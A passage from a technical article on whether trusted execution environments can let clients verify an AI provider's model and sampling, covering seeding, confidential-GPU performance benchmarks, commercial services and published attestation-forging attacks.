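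The measurement also describes the software only as it was at start-up. If an intruder later takes over the running program through a bug, the report doesn't change. This matters for the intruder that Rinberg and colleagues consider, who tries to smuggle out the model's weights.

### Random numbers inside the enclave

Server processors have a built-in random number generator. Software in the protected area (often called an enclave) can use it to seed the sampler, and the operator can't choose or see the seed. As long as the measured code draws only one seed per request, the provider can't try several seeds inside the enclave.

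The operator still controls the power and the network, so it can drop a request, delay it or make the client resend it. If the enclave takes a fresh seed each time, every repeat is a new draw. The operator can't read the encrypted replies, which makes it much harder to select among them, but it can usually see their length and timing. In the sky example, *clear* has five letters and the other three words have four. Unless the encryption pads replies to a standard length, the operator could discard every five-letter answer and wait for the client to retry. If it did this once per request, the frequency of *clear* would fall from 15% to 2.25%.

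An enclave could keep a list of the requests it has answered and refuse to answer any of them again. But the operator can restart the machine, and the list is then lost unless the enclave has stored it somewhere the operator can't erase or roll back.

A better solution is for the client to include a nonce in the encrypted request and for the measured code to compute the seed from it. The operator then gains almost nothing by discarding the first reply and retrying, because the same nonce produces the same seed. The operator still chooses which requests to batch together, which can slightly change the numerical results, so it keeps a little influence over the output unless the software is batch-invariant.

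A TEE also prevents the provider from foreseeing the reply, which the provider can do in Sable. The nonce stays encrypted until it reaches the enclave, and the people running the server can't compute the reply elsewhere.

Encryption also protects the reply on its way back if the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. If it ends at an ordinary web server in front of the enclave, the provider can edit the text there. The provider can still cut the connection partway through a reply, but if the enclave marks the end of every complete reply, the client will notice.

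To let a client convince somebody else later, the enclave would have to encrypt the session and also use a key covered by the attestation to sign the prompt, settings, nonce and reply together. For an open-weight model, a verifier could then also replay the signed reply, which would catch sampling bugs that the attestation can't reveal.

### The loss of speed

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare the same models with and without confidential mode. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for the Mozilla company Anonym, rented a single H100 in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200s. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in showing a small slowdown. The table gives each slowdown as a share of the speed without confidential mode.

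| GPUs and model | Requests at once | Throughput loss | Extra latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 100 | 14% | 12–16% for the whole reply |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 17% | 9% for the whole reply |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 64 | 39% | 58% to the first token, 51% per later token |
| One B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 64 | 1.7% | 2.3% to the first token, 1.7% per later token |
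| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B in 4 bits, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 | under 1% | – |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 32 | 1.5% | – |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 32 | about 3% | – |

Wang and colleagues' own figures for the H100 are higher. In a test with a fixed rate of requests, they report that throughput dropped by 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. They calculate these percentages by dividing the difference by the lower speed, measured in confidential mode. Dividing by the ordinary speed gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

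They also report that in confidential mode the first token took 22% longer with Mistral and 28% longer with Qwen. But the Mistral server was receiving ten requests per second and could complete only about 1.5, so the first token took more than four and a half minutes on average even without confidential mode. Most of that wait must have been in the queue, which grows when throughput falls. The figures in the table come from a different test, which kept the number of unfinished requests constant.

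On a single GPU, the slowdown in confidential mode comes mainly from a delay in each command the processor sends to the GPU, rather than from encrypting the data. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. With eight requests running together, vLLM sent about 185 commands for every step of Qwen3.5-9B, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and cut throughput by a third. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as one command would avoid nearly all of this delay.

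The 39% loss occurs right after the GPU picks a token, when it copies the token back to the main processor. SGLang normally does this while the GPU computes the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread and got almost all the speed back. When they wrote in June 2026, that change was not yet standard in the released serving engines, so a provider that simply switches on confidential mode may lose a third of its throughput.

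When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which slows them down. Most of the slowdown comes from processing the prompt, so it matters more for short replies. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the slowdown was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048, though single runs could be off by about two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went on the H100, so their losses of 14% to 17% may also be partly avoidable. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first. Even the worst of these figures is tiny compared with the overhead of a full cryptographic proof. Song reports that FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as the model takes to read it.

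Neither benchmark tested security. Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware's guarantees hold, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a standard check on start-up software, switched off.

### Deployed services

Companies already sell inference in TEEs, mainly to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one such service. Model Vault gives each customer separate machines, and Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can see the data. Cohere plans to open-source the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm the software doesn't log, export or leak anything.

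All of these promises concern privacy. An auditor who reads the published software for leaks could also read the sampler. For a customer to rely on that reading, Cohere would also have to provide a reproducible build that includes the weights and settings and whose measurement matches that of the live service.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a way to give a machine a secret key only if its attestation matches approved software. Cloud key brokers normally rely on the identity a program presents instead. The company says the purpose is to let machines share long-lived secrets as they start up and shut down. A model's developer could also encrypt its weights and use this method to release the key only to approved serving code. This would protect the developer against a dishonest host, but it would help the customer only if the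 approved code also refused to load any other weights.

Privacy can also make checking harder. If the provider can't see its customers' conversations, its engineers can't replay them to look for faults. They would have to run such checks inside the enclave and release only the results.

### Forged attestations

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the one that affects the newest machines. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the secret key used to prove that an Intel server is genuine and fully updated. With it, they could produce valid attestations for any software on any computer, even without a TEE.

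The attack extends to GPUs. NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a report from somebody else's GPU as their own (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). In one demonstration, a web interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The researchers also extracted cryptographic keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

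Coverage of these attacks focused on stolen data, but forged attestations are just as damaging to the three claims about sampling. A provider with a key that can forge attestations could run a cheaper model, choose its seeds and edit the replies, and clients would still see valid signatures and the expected measurement.

The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would require significant cost trade-offs. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. But Goodin found that NVIDIA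 had claimed elsewhere that its TEEs protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and he counted more than a dozen other organisations with similarly misleading statements.

The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

A software update can't remove the weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, server TEEs lack some protections of the earlier PC versions because they were designed to encrypt far more memory, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

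Most changes since then are meant to establish where a server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people confuse three things: isolating a program, proving which program is running, and vouching for who has custody of the machine. Ordinary attestation doesn't cover custody. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation endorses the machine. With all of these, the client must trust whoever vouches for the location.

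*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software, without physical access, to extract a root secret behind the attestations of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

The link between the attestation and the encrypted session has also proved weak. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. An attacker still needs a compromised machine to receive the connection, but could then use any model to answer the client.

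### Who has the servers?

A TEE's value as a check on sampling depends heavily on whether the provider can physically reach the machines. Suppose a model developer rents servers from a large cloud company. The developer has a motive to cut costs, but the cloud company controls the building. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres better resist attacks that require installing a device on the machine. To forge an attestation, the developer would need an accomplice inside the cloud company, a key taken from another machine, or a software flaw.

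If the provider owns the data centre, no outsider can stop it from physically tampering with the machines. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so the client is unprotected against tampering by the party it wants to check. The same is true of a small host or reseller with its own hardware. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

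Song, whose FlashProve-Next is a cryptographic alternative, also objects that TEEs make clients depend on the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and on the hardware not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. Song adds that TEEs restrict the provider to GPUs with a confidential mode, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a practical obstacle for a company like Anthropic, which serves some requests from TPUs.

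These objections would matter more for closed models if good alternatives existed, but FlashProve-Next has so far reached its intended number of checks only on a very small model. A TEE can cover every token of every reply from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, as well as its hidden prompt and reasoning. For a provider mainly tempted to save a little money on each request, extracting a key from a guarded server is also a far more serious step than quietly switching to a cheaper model, and it would be hard to explain as an engineering decision.

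However, nobody can quantify the chance that a TEE has failed, unlike the chance that a verifier accepts a false proof. An attacker who has extracted a signing key can forge reports that look the same as genuine ones, and clients may not find out until the chip maker revokes the key.
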